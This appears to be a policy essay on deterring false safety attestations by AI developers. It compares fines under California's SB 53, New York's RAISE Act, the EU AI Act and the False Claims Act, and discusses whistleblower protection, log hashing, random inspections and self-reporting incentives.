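Research on the effect of certification is mixed. In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that the market hardly responded. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that bank holding companies' shares rose when their chief executives certified, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. Both studies measured investors' beliefs, so they don't show whether the accounts became more accurate.

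Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found from company accounts that, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting useful spending to reach a target. The Act changed many things at once, so nobody can say how much of this shift came from certification. But something similar could happen at an AI developer, where an executive who could go to prison for misreporting a test might prefer not to have the test run.

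A draft of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior at an AI developer to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators dropped the perjury penalty before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed. SB 53, which California did adopt, fines the company rather than the person who signs.

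### What false cybersecurity scores have cost contractors

The closest existing penalties for a false attestation of technical competence come from the False Claims Act, which covers people who cheat the federal government out of money. A company that knowingly makes a false claim can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't escape liability by avoiding the facts.

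LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 (National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement*, 2026). Government assessors gave it −170. The company agreed to pay $507,144 (Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*), though the settlement does not establish that it was liable. MORSE Corp's score was off by somewhat less, but it paid about nine times as much. The payments presumably depend more on the value of the contracts than on the size of the error. In September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over allegations that one of its units had not met a defence contract's cybersecurity requirements (Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*).

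McLean (2026) reports in *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory* that a Justice Department official put the total from nine cybersecurity settlements under the Act in a year at $52 million. That averages just under $6 million each. Hogan Lovells (2026) counts only seven settlements in 2025, perhaps because the official was using the government's fiscal year. Cybersecurity is a small part of False Claims Act enforcement. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports that settlements and judgments of all kinds exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, a record.

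These cases are a useful precedent for AI regulators because the government bases them on the contract. A false statement about security is enough, even if no hacker has exploited the weakness. But the Act applies only where federal money is involved, so it could cover a developer that sells a model to a federal agency on false assurances about its safety, but not one that only sends California a false letter.

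### What AI laws say about false statements

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely believed her letter but never asked the testers anything might still be in breach.

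The fine for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The fining clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about its risks would break the law without facing a fine under that clause. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and no good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

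New York made a similar cut when it amended its RAISE Act, lowering the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has the same limits, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois law also bans false statements, with a good-faith exception.

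European fines can be far larger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The grounds in Article 101 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or negligently. For AI systems under national supervision, Article 99 sets a lower maximum for misleading replies to authorities, generally 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million.

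The word "incomplete" lets the EU penalize omissions more easily than California can. But this ground for a fine appears alongside the duty to answer the Commission's formal requests, so it may not cover a misleading blog post. If the AI Office doubts a developer's public claim, it can ask about it in a formal request, which must warn the company about the fine. The European Commission explains that the office worked mainly through technical dialogues with providers in the year before its powers began. Engineers may disclose more in dialogue, but a regulator should also get anything it intends to rely on in a formal answer.

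### When a false statement pays

A company that thinks only about money will make a false statement unless:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the statement

Suppose a false letter lets a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue release a model a few weeks early and earn an extra $50 million. In the table, one euro equals one dollar.

| Maximum fine | Amount for this developer | Chance of detection needed to deter |
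|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | Impossible |
| New York's original law, repeat violation | $30 million | Impossible |
| EU, misleading replies to national authorities (1%) | $500 million | Above 10% |
| EU, general-purpose models (3%) | $1.5 billion | Above 3.3% |

A $1 million fine could not deter this developer by itself, even if detection were certain. To deter it with fines, California would have to prove more than 50 violations, and SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. Fixed fines also burden the richest companies least, whereas percentage-based fines increase with a company's size.

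The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed 33 percent to deter a false statement. It would also have to exceed 33 percent if the company expected the full fine but the false statement were worth $500 million.

A developer that makes a false statement also risks more than a fine. It may lose customers, and SB 53 preserves the state's remedies under other laws. In its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI, which could cost the company much more than $1 million. These other consequences may be enough to deter a developer whose business depends on trust, but like fines, they arise only if someone discovers the false statement.

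The calculation applies to a signer who knows she is lying. A fine gives a sincere but mistaken signer a reason to check before signing only if it also covers carelessness, as the European rule does.

### How regulators could catch more false statements

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group wants stricter federal rules, but its description matches the text of the law.

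Employees are the most likely source of good tips, since a tester knows whether a colleague cut a test short. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share its contents with directors every quarter, so a warning can reach the directors even if managers would have held it back.

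Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. One amendment dropped contractors. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* is more positive, pointing out that every employee is protected when reporting false safety statements or other breaches of SB 53. Both are largely right. SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects any employee who reports a legal violation. An ordinary engineer who reports a false statement is therefore protected, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be. This is another reason to want precise attestations. When a company's statements are more definite, hiding a danger is more likely to break the law, so more employees can safely report it.

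Whistleblower protection is uneven elsewhere. New York removed its whistleblower section when it amended the RAISE Act. In the EU, the AI Office has a reporting tool, and people who report AI Act breaches have had legal protection against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in both chambers of the US Congress, would create a federal right to whistleblower protection. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill but wants it strengthened.

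Unlike these protections, the False Claims Act pays people for speaking up. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025, and Hogan Lovells describes these suits as the main basis for cybersecurity settlements. A share of a European fine might make up for a lost career in AI, but a share of a $1 million Californian fine would be too small.

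A tip is much more useful if records can confirm it. SB 53 makes developers keep what they redact from published documents, but it has no general rule about keeping test logs. A regulator could ask each company to send a hash of its logs on the day it signs its attestation. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator could not read the logs from the hash, but if she later demanded them, she could check that they were the originals.

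Inspections catch what nobody reports. It was a government assessment, according to the Department of Justice, that exposed LOGZONE's failings. Inspections need not be frequent if the fine is large. Suppose a letter contains 40 checkable statements, two of them false, and an inspector picks ten at random. The chance that she picks at least one of the false ones is:

1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 44%

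If she inspects one letter in ten and recognises a false statement when she sees one, the overall chance of detection is 4.4 percent. That would deter the $50 million lie under the maximum European fine, but under the Californian one, even inspecting every statement in every letter would not.

### When penalties make companies say less

Heavy penalties can also make attestations worse. A developer that risks a $1.5 billion penalty for a wrong sentence will have its lawyers remove every sentence that isn't required and hedge the rest. The regulator would then receive fewer false statements but also learn less.

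Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that firms provided less information after their shareholders sued them over misleading disclosures. But legal risk can also lead companies to disclose more when disclosure protects them. American securities law shields a company's forecasts from some lawsuits if the company gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) found that, when listing such risks was voluntary, firms more exposed to lawsuits listed more risks, updated them more often and described them in more readable language.

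A regulator can also limit what companies leave out by requiring every developer to fill in the same fields (the test, the version, the threshold, the result, the known gaps), which makes a blank easy to see. New York could do this because the amended RAISE Act lets its new oversight office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar power. Ziosi and co-authors list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the design choices California faces. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot drop a commitment without disclosing the change.

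The other remedy is to protect companies that promptly admit a mistake. Suppose a developer discovers in June that its March letter was wrong, and sees a 5 percent chance that anyone else will find out. Under the maximum European fine, silence has an expected cost of $75 million. If the regulator promised to cut the fine to $10 million for admissions within ten days, coming forward would be cheaper than silence as long as the embarrassment and repairs cost less than $65 million. Under the Californian maximum, silence has an expected cost of only $50,000, so even waiving the fine entirely would be worth very little to the company.

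When national authorities set fines under the EU AI Act, they should consider, where appropriate, whether the company reported the breach itself. The article on fines for general-purpose models requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments and keep fines proportionate, but it does not mention self-reporting. The Commission could clarify whether self-reporting counts by publishing a policy on how much it will reduce a fine for an early admission.

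Such a policy needs limits. An AI regulator could set a deadline for admissions, as the American reporting scheme for pilots does, and exclude companies that lied or came forward only after an inspector contacted them. An admission should reduce the fine but not the duty to fix the problem. If the March letter understated what a model can do, the developer would still have to add the missing safeguards or withdraw the model until they were in place.
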